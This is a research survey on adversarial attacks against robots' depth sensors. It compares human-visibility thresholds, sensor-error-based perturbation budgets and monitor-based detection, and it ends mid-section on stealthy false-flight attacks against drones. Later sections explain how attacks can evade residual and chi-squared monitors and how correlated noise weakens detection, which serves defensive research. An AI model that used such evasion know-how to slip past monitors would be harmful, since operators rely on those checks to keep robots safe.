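### Just-noticeable differences in brightness and depth

Some of the variation between images follows known rules. *PC-JND* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) begins with Weber's law, which holds that a change becomes noticeable when it reaches a fixed proportion of the original stimulus. It then describes two effects that models of visibility usually include. People are less sensitive to noise on very dark or very bright backgrounds than on mid-grey ones. They are also less sensitive to noise where the image already contains fine detail, an effect called contrast masking.

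Noise is easier to see in many depth images because they have little fine detail to mask it. A photograph of a brick wall is full of detail that can hide a change of a few levels. The depth image of that wall is almost a smooth gradient, so the same noise stands out. Changes are harder to notice around the edges of objects, where the depth image already has large jumps.

A greyscale depth image shows distance as brightness, whereas a stereoscopic display shows it through the offset between the left-eye and right-eye views. Engineers have measured how much depth can change on stereoscopic displays before viewers notice. *A modified model of the just noticeable depth difference and its application* describes the usual method, in which the experimenter increases the depth difference between two objects until a viewer perceives it. Because an object's apparent size also changes as it moves, the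 paper corrects the size so that viewers judge depth alone.

The resulting thresholds are specific to a particular display. De Silva, Ekmekcioglu and colleagues (2016), in *Display-dependent preprocessing of depth maps based on just-noticeable depth difference modeling*, derived theirs by experiment on a stereoscopic screen and used them to remove depth detail that viewers would not notice. *A ParaBoost Stereoscopic Image Quality Assessment (PBSIQA) System* (2016) gives one reason such detail exists. An 8-bit depth image has 256 possible values, but a comfortable 3D picture uses far fewer distinct offsets. If a screen used 40 offsets, each would cover about six neighbouring depth values, which would look identical.

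The range of depth errors that people don't notice can be large. *Just noticeable disparity error-based depth coding for three-dimensional video* (2014) used this range to compress depth video and reported a 34% saving in data. An attacker could in principle hide changes in the same range. But these thresholds come from people watching video, and an error they don't notice may still matter to a robot.

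### The same shift on different displays

Over a depth range of 100 m, a perturbation of ε = 1/255 is a shift of 39 cm. This shift is one grey level out of 255 on a screen that shows 0 to 100 m, but 20 levels on a screen that shows 0 to 5 m. The attack and the robot's behaviour are the same in both cases, and only the operator's display setting differs.

| Display | Wall at 2 m | Wall at 10 m |
|---|---|---|
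| Grey, 0 to 100 m | 1 level | 1 level |
| Grey, 0 to 20 m | 5 levels | 5 levels |
| Grey, 0 to 5 m | 20 levels | No change (white before and after) |
| Grey, inverse depth, full scale at 0.5 m | 10 to 16 levels | About half a level |
| Point cloud in a headset, seen from the sensor's position | 3 to 4 pixels of offset between the eyes | About a seventh of a pixel |
| Point cloud in a headset, seen from the side at the same distance | About 110 pixels | About 22 pixels |

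The headset rows assume eyes 6.3 cm apart and the headset that Fan, Zhang and colleagues used, which has about ten pixels per degree.

Sen and colleagues found that people noticed a changed square at a median of 6 or 12 levels, depending on the photograph. By that standard, a change of one level would go unnoticed, while a change of 20 would be obvious to someone comparing the image with the original. Noise would be even more visible, because neighbouring pixels can change in opposite directions. On the 0 to 5 m display, they could then differ by 40 levels, which would cover a smooth wall in speckle.

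The narrow display turns everything beyond 5 m white, so the operator cannot see an attack on the far end of a corridor, and no single setting shows every shift well.

A colour map can magnify small differences. In a common rainbow palette, each colour channel goes from zero to full over about a quarter of the range, so a change of one grey level becomes a change of about four levels in red, green or blue. Visibility probably increases less than fourfold, because people are less sensitive to a change in one channel than to a change in all three. On the panda image, observers noticed changes to the red value of 288 scattered pixels at a median of 57.5 levels, but changes to all three channels of 96 pixels at a median of 31. Rainbow palettes also have bands where the hue changes quickly, so a shift across a band is easier to see than an equal shift within one.

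In a point-cloud view, software draws each pixel as a point in space. Moving a point along the sensor's line of sight barely changes the picture seen from the sensor's position, so a viewer there must rely on the slight difference between what each eye sees. The displacement is easy to see from the side. A view that the operator can rotate is therefore a much stricter test than a fixed one.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues measured how visible compression is in this kind of display. Volunteers wore the headset and walked around 34 point clouds of objects such as fruit, toys and statues, comparing each original with compressed versions. For most clouds, they noticed colour compression at a milder setting than shape compression. This hints that people tolerate errors in geometry fairly well. But the thresholds do not transfer directly to attacks, because compression blurs and simplifies a shape,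 while an attacker can choose how to move each point.

Motion also affects visibility. *Effectiveness of 3VQM in Capturing Depth Inconsistencies* (2018) describes how depth errors that vary over time appear in 3D video as flicker around flat regions. An attack that recomputes its pattern for every image could flicker similarly, and a test with still images would miss this. A fixed pattern would not flicker, though it might look like dirt on the lens.

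There appears to be no published study in which people judged attacked depth images. *Hardening RGB-D Object Recognition Systems against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2023) uses PGD to attack a system that recognises objects from colour and depth. It finds that attacking depth alone takes a larger budget than attacking both, but it measures the damage to accuracy, not what a viewer would see. Hickling and colleagues call a change to their depth images visually undetectable, but they have no body of observer studies to rely on. A suitable test would show observers a mix of clean and attacked depth video at the operator's usual settings and count false alarms.

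### People watching a surgical robot

The closest evidence about a supervised robot comes from *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which uses colour video rather than depth images. In the study, a surgeon supervises a robot over a network while a learned policy performs part of the operation, and the attacker alters the video in transit.

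The team ran 620 physical trials with a da Vinci research robot on artificial tissue. In the debridement task, the robot picked up a piece of foam representing dead tissue and dropped it into a container. In the suturing task, it pushed a needle through a raised wound. Each of the three policies, ACT, Diffusion Policy and π₀, took a 224 × 224 pixel colour image and the robot's joint positions as input. ACT predicts short sequences of movements. Diffusion Policy is a type of policy that Kalra and colleagues also attacked. π₀ is a larger model that also takes language instructions.

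Jin and colleagues compared three attacks to random noise. The first, a universal pattern (UAP), is the same in every image, as in the attack by Kalra and colleagues. The second, PGD, computes a new change for each image. Both have a limit ε, but the paper gives no value for it. The third, the temporal photometric attack (TPA), has no such limit and uses a trained network to produce changes that resemble a shift in brightness, contrast or gamma (the curve relating pixel values to brightness).

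In attacks meant simply to disrupt the task, the robot succeeded this often in ten trials:

| Condition | Debridement: ACT | Diffusion | π₀ | Suturing: ACT | Diffusion | π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Random noise | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| UAP | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| PGD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TPA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Random noise reduced the number of successes by at most one in ten runs, so altered pixels alone do not explain the failures. No run succeeded under PGD or TPA. The evidence for UAP is weaker in some cases, since a drop from nine successes to six could be chance with so few trials.

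The attacks could also aim to push one joint in a direction the attacker chose. These attacks made most runs fail too, but only TPA moved the joint appreciably in that direction. Jin and colleagues report an average 61% drop in success across all the attacks. This drop is in percentage points, since their tables show average success falling from about 72% to 11%, a relative drop of about 85%.

They assessed visibility with SSIM, a version of SSIM that compares consecutive attacked images, and a small test on people. In a total of 27 trials, nine students from the laboratory who were not involved in the project watched recordings of attacked debridement runs and pressed a key when they noticed anomalous behaviour.

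| Attack | SSIM with the clean image | SSIM between consecutive images | Average time to notice | Gripper's deviation from its normal path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAP | 0.94–0.95 | 0.989–0.993 | 6.3 s | 11.7 mm |
| PGD | 0.96–0.97 | 0.936–0.991 | 1.8 s | 12.1 mm |
| TPA | 0.68–0.81 | 0.986–0.987 | 5.2 s | 43.4 mm |

PGD altered the images least, as measured by ordinary SSIM, but the students noticed it first because its computation visibly slowed the video. A faster computer might have removed that clue. TPA altered the images most and went unnoticed for more than five seconds. With UAP and TPA, the students tended to press the key after the gripper had drifted off the board or missed the foam. They were reacting to the robot's movements, so the test does not show whether they could see the altered pixels.

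No surgeon took part in the experiment, although the abstract describes disruptive attacks as interrupting the policy without a surgeon noticing. A surgeon might react sooner than a student, or later if occupied with something else. The students knew they were looking for anomalies, and because every recording contained an attack, the results give no false-alarm rate. Jin and colleagues call the experiment informal, and it supports only the rough conclusion that alert viewers can take several seconds to notice an attack, by which time the gripper may be centimetres off course.

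### Whether anyone watches the depth images

One objection to a human test is that nobody looks at an autonomous robot's depth images. A delivery drone, for example, passes them straight to its policy. If no person sees the images, a limit based on human eyesight does not constrain the attacker, who could use a budget of 50 levels as freely as a budget of one level.

Many robots do have supervisors, and Redgrave and Czajka argue that this makes small budgets more dangerous. At 8/255, they write, even an untrained operator could usually identify why a model had failed, while at 1/255 the failure would go unexplained. For depth sensors, this holds only if the operator's screen shows the depth images. An operator with an ordinary colour view could watch a drone fly into a wall without seeing any sign of the attack. Even a depth display looks normal if the attacker alters the data after the robot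 copies it to the screen.

In those cases an operator can still notice odd movements, as the students did, but has little time. A drone flying at 1 m/s covers more than 5 m in the time the students took to notice UAP or TPA. The size of the change in the image then matters less than how quickly the robot does something strange.

An investigator reviewing a crash is a more demanding observer because they can replay the recorded depth images slowly, narrow the display range, rotate the point cloud and look for speckle on surfaces that should be smooth. With a narrower range, a change of one level on the operator's screen may be 20 levels on theirs. They still lack the original images, so a wall that has moved as a whole may look normal unless they can compare it with a map or a colour image. If the robot recorded its depth images before the attacker altered them, the recording will not show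 the changes. To detect the attack, the investigator would have to run the policy again on those images and find that its commands do not match what the robot did.

Review cannot prevent the first crash, but it affects whether the owner blames an attacker or a faulty policy, and so whether the attacker can use the same method again. An attacker who plans only one crash does not have this reason to keep the change invisible.

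## The case for a budget set by the sensor's own error

A robot must be able to cope with its depth sensor's ordinary errors before it is ready for use, even if nobody looks at the depth images. One could therefore allow an attacker any distortion the sensor might have produced by itself. This budget is in metres, and it grows with distance if the sensor is less accurate farther away.

Some LiDAR researchers already state perturbation limits in centimetres. Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, set limits of 0.5 to 10 cm on how far an attacker could move each measured point, and argued that such changes are plausible even without an attacker because LiDARs have range errors. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*, took a limit of 2 cm from sensor specifications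 and shifted points at random, without simulating an attacker, to test whether the normal error of a working LiDAR could disrupt an obstacle detector.

Both teams used KITTI, a set of driving recordings from a Velodyne HDL-64E. Pham and colleagues quote an accuracy of 5 cm from that sensor's manual, so the 10 cm budget is twice the stated error and the 2 cm limit is less than half of it. Zhang, Hou and Yuan apply the same cap at every distance, while Pham and colleagues include a variant in which the shift depends on the obstacle's distance.

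### How a stereo camera's error grows with distance

The offset of a point between a stereo camera's two images is called the disparity, and it shrinks as the point moves away. Let z be the distance to the surface, d the disparity in pixels, f the focal length in pixels, and B the baseline, which is the distance between the two lenses. Then

z = f·B / d

Differentiating gives dz/dd = −f·B/d², and substituting d = f·B/z turns this into −z²/(f·B). If the camera misjudges the disparity by a small amount Δd, it misjudges the distance by about

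Δz = z²·Δd / (f·B)

With a focal length of 600 pixels, a baseline of 5 cm and a matching error of 0.1 pixel, the disparity at 2 m is 15 pixels and the depth error is 1.3 cm. At 6 m the disparity is 5 pixels, and the same matching error causes a depth error of 12 cm.

These values are realistic for a small camera. Intel's *BKM For Tuning D435 and D415 Cameras Webinar Rev3* lists a baseline of 50 mm for the RealSense D435, a common robot camera. Its 87° field of view implies a focal length of about 450 pixels for an image 848 pixels wide, or about 670 pixels for a width of 1,280. Intel's *BKMs Tuning RealSense D4xx Cam* gives a matching error below 0.1 pixel for a well-calibrated camera viewing a textured wall.

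A uniform ε has a different shape. Over a 10 m depth range, 1/255 allows a shift of 3.9 cm everywhere:

| Distance | Error of the example camera | Shift allowed by 1/255 | Shift divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.3 cm | 3.9 cm | 12 |
| 2 m | 1.3 cm | 3.9 cm | 2.9 |
| 3.4 m | 3.9 cm | 3.9 cm | 1 |
| 6 m | 12 cm | 3.9 cm | 0.33 |
| 10 m | 33 cm | 3.9 cm | 0.12 |

The uniform budget allows distortions larger than this camera's typical error at depths below about 3.4 m, but excludes distortions that the camera routinely produces at greater depths. The crossover depends on the depth range used for normalisation, and is at 1.9 m for a 3 m range and 10.8 m for a 100 m range.

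With inverse-depth encoding, the shift allowed by a uniform ε already grows with distance in the same way as a stereo camera's error. If the nearest distance in the image is 0.5 m, an ε of 1/255 allows a shift about 2.4 times the example camera's error at every distance, and an ε of 1/600 allows a shift equal to that error.

The formula does not apply to sensors that measure travel time. If a time-of-flight camera modulates its light at 100 MHz, a phase error of one degree causes a depth error of about 4 mm at any distance. But the phase error grows when less light returns, so distant and dark surfaces are still harder to measure. A LiDAR's error can be nearly constant over much of its range, so a small enough uniform ε suits it well. An error of 5 cm over a 100 m depth range corresponds to an ε of 0.0005, or about an eighth of a pixel level.

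### Error figures from makers and independent tests

Manufacturers usually state accuracy as a percentage at one distance. Intel specifies an error of at most 2% for its D400 series, up to 2 m and over 80% of the field of view. For the D455, whose lenses are 95 mm apart, Intel claims less than 2% at 4 m. Dividing the stereo formula by z shows that relative error is proportional to distance, so a camera with 2% error at 2 m should have about 4% at 4 m.

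Rustler, Volprecht and Hoffmann (2025), in *Empirical Comparison of Four Stereoscopic Depth Sensing Cameras for Robotics Applications*, pointed four cameras at a flat surface and measured its true distance with a laser. At each of 13 distances from 0.6 to 4 m, they recorded 30 images and analysed a 10 cm square in the centre. They computed the bias, which is the difference between the average measurement and the true distance, and the standard deviation, which is the spread around that average. Converted to centimetres, their results were:

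| Camera | Maker's figure | Measured bias | Measured standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealSense D435, at 2 m | under 4 cm | 3.7 cm | 1.5 cm |
| StereoLabs ZED 2, at 2 m | under 1.6 cm | 0.4 cm | 0.3 cm |
| RealSense D455, at 4 m | under 8 cm | 0.5 cm | 12.2 cm |
| Luxonis OAK-D Pro, at 4 m | under 8 cm | 6.6 cm | 5.9 cm |

Rustler and colleagues note that makers do not always explain what they mean by accuracy. The D455's average measurement was nearly perfect, but its individual measurements varied by more than the maker's figure of 2%. Whether it met its specification depends on whether that figure refers to the error of the average or the spread of individual measurements.

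By the stereo formula, the D435's spread of 1.5 cm corresponds to a matching error of about 0.08 pixel, which agrees with Intel's guide. The D455's spread corresponds to about 0.3 pixel, three times the guide's limit. A budget for the D455 based on 0.1 pixel would have allowed 3.8 cm at 4 m, where this camera's readings varied by 12 cm. These results come from one camera of each model, on one surface in one hallway, so another D455 might do better. But they suggest that anyone who wants a sensor-based budget should measure their own sensor.

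Pham and colleagues quote LiDAR errors of 5 cm for the Velodyne and 3 cm for the Ouster OS2, whose precision varies with distance. *Robust Global-Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors* (2026) tests a driving controller under random range noise with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The example stereo camera reaches a 5 cm error at about 3.9 m, so a budget in metres that suits one type of sensor may be badly wrong for another.

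### Noise, bias, gaps and false points

The standard deviation describes random noise, which differs from one measurement to the next, but does not set an upper limit on it. If the noise follows a normal distribution, about 0.27% of measurements are off by more than three standard deviations. An image of 848 by 480 pixels would contain about 1,100 such measurements, so an ordinary image would exceed a budget of three standard deviations per pixel.

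Bias moves a whole surface the same way and stays the same from image to image. An attack adds to this bias because it changes the sensor's reading, not the true distance. Rustler and colleagues found that the D435 overestimates distance beyond about a metre. If an attack made a wall at 2 m appear another 3.7 cm farther away, the total error would be 7.5 cm. A designer who allowed only for the sensor's own error would have too little margin.

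Missing pixels are common too. NIST's *depth camera image quality definition and measurement* rates a camera as good if more than 99% of the pixels on a flat target have a reading, and as poor below 98%. Even 1% of an 848 by 480 image is about 4,000 pixels. If the camera records a missing reading as zero, the value of a pixel at 2 m changes by 2 m. Working sensors constantly produce changes this large, but a budget of a few centimetres would not allow them.

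False points often appear along the outlines of objects. If a laser beam falls partly on a chair at 1 m and partly on the wall behind it at 5 m, the sensor can report a surface between them, where there is nothing. Stereo cameras have a related problem because they match small patches of the image, and a patch at an outline covers two surfaces. In Rustler and colleagues' tests with household objects only 60 cm away, the D455 did not detect the hole in a pitcher's handle, and the ZED 2 missed half of the handle.

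A single cap cannot suit both the small errors that affect every pixel and the large errors that affect a few. A cap of 4 m would allow the false points around the chair, but it would also let the attacker move every wall by 4 m. The controller test in *Robust Global-Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors* therefore treats false points separately from range noise. In some scans, it sets 12% of the beams in a 40° forward sector to 10 cm, as if something were just in front of the sensor.

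### Errors that engineers already train for

Some engineers simulate all these errors when they train a control policy. *CAP* (2026) presents a walking controller for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with a RealSense D435i camera. During training, the simulator corrupts the depth images in five ways and adjusts the severity to how well the robot is walking. It draws the settings from these ranges:

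| Corruption | Nominal | Degraded | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of noise that changes at each step | 0.01–0.05 | 0.05–0.4 | 0.05–0.4 |
| Standard deviation of a bias that lasts for the whole run | 0.005–0.025 | 0.05–0.4 | 0.05–0.4 |
| Chance that a pixel is invalid | 1–2% | 10–60% | 10–60% |
| Size of blocked patches, in pixels | 10–15 | 20–30 | 20–30 |
| Thickness of a blocked strip at the image border, as a share of the image | 5–15% | 15–60% | 25–75% |
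| Share of the run in which the whole image fails | 0 | 5–40% | 20–100% |

*CAP* gives no unit for the noise and bias. If they are in metres, the nominal noise is 1 to 5 cm, close to what Rustler and colleagues measured for the D435 at 2 m and beyond, and the degraded noise goes up to 40 cm. The patches are large relative to the network's input of 64 by 48 pixels, since a square 30 pixels on a side would cover 29% of it. On platforms, gaps and hurdles, where the robot has to see what is ahead, the training leaves out the severe settings and limits complete failure to 5% of the run.

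*Cross-Modal Reinforcement Learning for Navigation with Degraded Depth Measurements* (Sawant, Zanatta et al., 2026) describes a drone policy that can fall back on a greyscale image where depth is missing. The corruption used in training removes depth measurements instead of shifting them. In a random subset of the simulated training environments, square patches 1 to 30 pixels wide cover half of the depth image. The small patches represent speckle and isolated gaps, and the large ones represent reflective or featureless surfaces.

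The researchers then flew a real drone through seven obstacle courses with the infrared projector of its D455 switched off, which makes matching much harder on plain surfaces. On average, 25 to 30% of the depth pixels were degraded, with peaks of 41 to 61%. The peak exceeded 50% in two of the flights, so training with half the image missing was not excessive.

Both teams also moved the simulated camera slightly, because no one can mount a camera perfectly. The humanoid's camera shifts by up to 2 cm along each axis and tilts by up to 2° up or down and 1° in the other directions. Sawant and colleagues allow shifts of 5 cm and tilts of 3°. A small tilt can matter more than a shift of a few centimetres. If a camera 1.2 m above the floor tilts up by 2°, a pixel that should show the floor 2 m ahead shows a point about 15 cm farther along the line of sight. This error is several times the D435's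 noise at that distance, and it varies smoothly across the whole floor.

Training on random errors does not prove that a policy can withstand an attacker who chooses them, as the MNIST experiment of Goodfellow and colleagues showed. This matters less when only a few numbers describe the error. A camera offset has six (three for position and three for angle), so a fleet of robots in daily use will eventually meet combinations close to the worst one. Random noise in 400,000 pixels will practically never reproduce an attacker's pattern. A robot that crashes under the worst small tilt therefore needs fixing even if nobody ever attacks it, but one that crashes only under an exact pattern of pixel noise may run safely for years until somebody computes that pattern.

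### Patterns that a size limit ignores

The argument so far has a serious weakness. Real sensor errors have patterns in space and time that a change may not match, so the change can be smaller than the sensor's error at every pixel and still look unlike anything the sensor would produce.

These patterns can differ greatly, as the four stereo cameras show. Rustler and colleagues compared the direction each small piece of the measured surface faced with that of the real surface. At the longer distances, the two RealSense cameras were off by around 60°, so a flat wall came out rough. The OAK-D Pro tends to place points in flat layers, so it stayed within about 6° even though its measurements at 4 m had a standard deviation of nearly 6 cm. A budget of 6 cm for each pixel would let an attacker turn the wall into jagged relief, which this camera hardly ever produces by itself.

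Even on rough surfaces, the noise is correlated between neighbouring pixels. In its guide to calibrating D400 cameras, RealSense describes the noise on a flat wall as bumps and compares it to an egg carton. The bumps form because the camera matches a patch around each pixel, and the patches of neighbouring pixels overlap heavily, so their errors tend to be similar. An FGSM pattern can jump sharply between neighbouring pixels, and it lacks the mix of many small errors and a few large ones that is usual in sensor noise.

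The pattern of a change also affects how much harm it does. Zhang, Hou and Yuan attacked SECOND, a detector that sorts LiDAR points into small boxes before it looks for cars and people. Under a PGD attack with a 10 cm limit, the detector kept 94% of its normal accuracy. When they reversed the direction of the changes under the same limit, it kept only 71%. The ordinary attack did little damage, apparently because the moved points landed in different boxes, which broke up the pattern the attacker had computed.

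Pham and colleagues found that random shifts of less than 2 cm could change the number of detected obstacles by up to 17.5%. Larger and more targeted changes raised this to 23.5%. One of their tests imitates poor calibration by moving the selected points of an obstacle in the same direction. A 2 cm shift can therefore represent either noise or a calibration fault.

Sensor errors also differ in how they change over time. Noise varies from image to image, while a calibration error persists until somebody recalibrates the sensor. The standard deviations that Rustler and colleagues report combine variation across the surface with variation between images, so a designer cannot tell from them how much of the D455's 12 cm varied between images. Late data produces another pattern. The LiDAR controller test delays every scan by 200 ms and has a 30% chance of repeating the previous scan. At 1 m/s,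 a 200 ms delay makes a wall ahead appear 20 cm too far away, even without noise. Monitoring software can test for some of these patterns, but a limit on size alone does not account for them.

### A budget in multiples of the sensor's error

Supporters of a sensor-based budget can answer by limiting both the size and the pattern. Let σ(z) be the standard deviation of the sensor's noise at distance z, and limit the change at pixel i to

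|δᵢ| ≤ k·σ(zᵢ)

where k is a number that the tester chooses. FGSM and PGD need little modification. With linear encoding and a depth range D, each pixel gets its own limit, εᵢ = k·σ(zᵢ)/D. If k is 3, an attacker of the example camera could move a surface by 4 cm at 2 m and by 36 cm at 6 m. Over a 10 m range, that is about one pixel level for the near surface and nine for the far one.

A method for limiting the pattern already exists, though not for depth images. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, replaced the usual limit on the norm of δ with a limit on the norm of Ωδ, where Ω is a matrix. If Ω has entries only on its diagonal, it gives each input its own weight, and weights of 1/σ(zᵢ) would produce the distance-dependent budget. A full matrix can also take account of inputs that vary together. For this they use the Mahalanobis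 distance:

√(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ) ≤ ε

The covariance matrix Σ records how much each input varies and how strongly it varies with the others. For a depth image, it would describe the sensor's errors. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the same σ and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Moving both pixels back by σ gives a Mahalanobis distance of 1.0. Moving one back and the other forward by σ gives 4.5, because the sensor rarely makes that error. The maximum norm is σ for both changes.

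Erdemir and colleagues prove that if the data follows a normal distribution, a tighter limit on this distance keeps the altered inputs more consistent with that distribution. They also trained classifiers for malware, credit risk and spam on attacks with such limits. At about the same average attack size, these classifiers resisted realistic attacks better than classifiers trained with a uniform limit. This supports the general idea, but their matrix described the data rather than an instrument's errors, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the method would work on a depth sensor.

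The Mahalanobis limit also needs a cap on each pixel, because it measures the total change. Ordinary noise in an image of 848 by 480 pixels adds up to a distance of about 640, so a limit loose enough to allow that noise would let an attacker concentrate the whole change in one pixel. If the pixels' errors were independent, the attacker could move that pixel by 640σ, or more than 8 m for a surface at 2 m.

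Other errors need their own limits. A tester could allow a steady shift up to the measured bias, as many missing pixels as the sensor loses in normal use, and false points only along outlines. Each addition makes the budget more realistic but requires more measurements. Those measurements depend on the scene, because stereo cameras measure shiny, transparent and featureless surfaces poorly. A budget measured on a plain wall would be too small for a glass door, where an attacker could hide a much larger change.

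An attacker does not have to stay within any of these limits. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) agrees that limits borrowed from images do not suit LiDAR, because people do not look at point clouds. But it bases its own limit on what the attacker's equipment can do to the sensor, whether or not the result resembles a normal error. The sensor's error only determines how large a change can pass for a normal error.

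On this view, a more accurate sensor leaves an attacker a smaller budget. According to a 2026 press release on Business Wire, a new depth camera halves the noise, which would also halve the change an attacker could hide in it at any given distance. The robot benefits from the smaller budget only if its software compares the readings with the expected error and responds when they don't fit.

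## The case for judging detectability by monitoring software

A monitor is software that checks a robot's readings and raises an alarm when they look wrong. Control security, the branch of engineering that studies attacks on feedback systems, uses the monitor, instead of a human observer, to judge whether an attack is detectable. *On the Stealth of Unbounded Attacks Under Non-Negative-Kernel Feedback* (2025) measures an attack's success by the harm it does while undetected. On this view, an attack is hidden if the robot's monitor cannot distinguish attacked data from normal data at a false-alarm rate the operator can accept.

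This standard doesn't limit how much an attack can change a pixel's depth. The monitor may miss a shift of several metres if it fits everything else the robot measures, but flag a shift of a millimetre if it forms a pattern that the monitor tests for.

### How a residual test works

Many monitors test residuals, which are the differences between measured and predicted readings. Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at 1 m/s and records ten depth images per second. The last image put the wall at 6.00 m, so the monitor predicts 5.90 m for the next one. An attack adds 39 cm, so the reading is 6.29 m and the residual is 39 cm.

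The monitor compares this residual with those from normal flight. If those have a standard deviation of 12 cm, the new residual is 3.25 standard deviations, or 10.6 when squared. If the residuals are normally distributed, only 1% of clean readings have a squared value above 6.6. A monitor with its threshold at 6.6 would therefore raise an alarm.

For many readings at once, *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives the usual formula:

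g = rᵀ S⁻¹ r

Here r is the list of residuals and S is their covariance matrix. Engineers call this a χ² (chi-squared) test, after the distribution that g follows when the residuals are normal. Real residuals seldom are, so setting the threshold from recorded data is safer. *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026) sets it at the level that only the desired share of residuals from attack-free runs exceeds. That share, the false-alarm rate, has to be tiny for a robot in continuous use. At ten images per second, a rate of 1% means a false alarm every ten seconds on average, and one false alarm per hour requires a rate of 1 in 36,000.

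A residual measures how far a reading is from the monitor's prediction, which can differ from the reading's actual error. If the monitor predicts each image from the one before, the wall's jump causes one large residual, and the next prediction starts from the false distance. An error that builds up slowly may never cause a large residual. One remedy is a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small excesses over many readings and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Another is an independent measurement. If the depth images imply an approach at 0.9 m/s while the motion sensors give 1 m/s, the two estimates of the wall's position differ by a metre after ten seconds.

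### The limit on any monitor

Some attacks are hard to detect whatever the monitor's design. Let P be the probability distribution of attacked data and Q that of normal data. Any monitor divides the possible readings into those that raise an alarm and those that do not. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability of an alarm under P, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability of an alarm under Q. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of readings, so no monitor can do better than

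TPR − FPR ≤ TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL/2)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over attacked data, of the log of the ratio of a reading's probability under attack to its probability without one. The best possible monitor compares these two probabilities directly, but its error rates are usually hard to calculate, so Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues (2025) use KL instead in *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks*. They rely on the fact that any monitor's false-alarm and miss rates add up to at least 1 − √(KL/2). If KL is zero, the two distributions are identical and no monitor can do better than guessing.

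For example, an attack might change the depth at every pixel of a 32,768-pixel image, the size of each image in Hickling and colleagues' drone study, by 0.1σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For a camera with 1.5 cm of noise, the change is 1.5 mm. This example assumes that the noise is normal and independent between pixels, and that the monitor has the true scene for comparison.

If the monitor's designer knows the attacker's pattern, then

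KL = 32,768 × 0.1² / 2 ≈ 164

The bound √(164/2) is about 9. Two rates can differ by at most 1, so the bound places no limit on the difference. A simple test detects the attack. The monitor flips the sign of the residual wherever the pattern is negative, then sums the results. Noise largely cancels in the sum while the attack accumulates, so attacked images score about 18 standard deviations above clean ones.

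If the attacker chooses each pixel's direction at random and the designer does not know the choice, the sum no longer helps. The attack only widens the spread of residuals slightly, from σ to 1.005σ. KL falls to about 0.8 (32,768 × 0.1⁴ / 4), so TPR can exceed FPR by at most 0.64. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, no monitor could detect more than about 65% of the attacked images, and a test that adds up the squared residuals would detect about 15%.

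A monitor usually gets more than one image. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on LiDAR data, runs each simulated attack for 32 frames, or about 3.2 seconds. If the random pattern lasted that long, with new directions in every image, KL would add up to about 26, and the sum of squared residuals would be about 7 standard deviations above normal. A pattern that stays the same is even easier to detect, because averaging the images reduces the noise and leaves the pattern.

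### What a real monitor lacks

These figures are optimistic because they assume independent noise and a known scene. With correlated noise and a known change, KL is half the square of the Mahalanobis distance that Erdemir and colleagues used to limit attacks. Suppose that all pixels in each 8 × 8 block share the same error, a crude model of a stereo camera matching overlapping patches. The image then contains only 512 independent measurements, and moving the whole scene back by 0.1σ gives a KL of 2.6 instead of 164. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, even a monitor built for this change would miss about half of the attacked images.

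Jagged patterns should still stand out, but a monitor can use this only if it has an accurate covariance matrix of the sensor's errors. That matrix has about 537 million distinct entries for an image of this size and changes with the scene, so engineers have to simplify it. If they ignore the correlation entirely, the sum of squared residuals varies eight times as much in normal use as they expect, and false alarms are constant. Raising the threshold stops the false alarms but also makes the monitor miss the random pattern, which now shifts the sum by only 0.16 standard deviations.

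The monitor also has to predict the scene from earlier images and an estimate of the drone's motion. A small error in the estimated angle misplaces every outline in the prediction, so the residual along those outlines can be several metres even without an attack.

A monitor can look for general signs of an attack even if nobody knows the attacker's pattern. For a class of linear systems, *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) shows that an attack becomes less stealthy if residuals start to depend on earlier ones or if their distribution differs from the one in normal operation. A misaligned camera could cause the same signs, so such an alarm does not establish that the robot was attacked.

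### False flights that fit the drone's motion

An attacker who controls a robot's sensors has little reason to keep the changes small. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022) make this argument in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* and derive conditions under which an attacker can force a system into an unsafe state while staying hidden from any monitor. Good control can help the attacker, because the guarantee that the attack stays hidden is stronger when the controlled system settles back to its normal state faster.

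In *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2023) tested the theory on a simulated quadcopter. The drone had to follow a moving vehicle or land on it, using a downward-facing colour camera to find a printed marker on the vehicle. Two monitors, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%, checked for attacks. One applied a χ² test to the residuals of a Kalman filter, which combines predictions with sensor readings to estimate the drone's motion. The other used an LSTM, a neural network with memory.

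The attacker could read and replace the camera images, position readings and motion readings. They supplied data from a false flight that obeyed the drone's dynamics, rather than adding noise. This flight began almost exactly where the real one was and gradually diverged, and the marker in the images moved to match the false flight.

When following the vehicle, the drone drifted up to 3 m off course, at which point the vehicle left the camera's view. When landing, it ended up 1 m from the marker. Alarm rates averaged over ten runs stayed close to 1% as long as the false flight started close enough to the real one:

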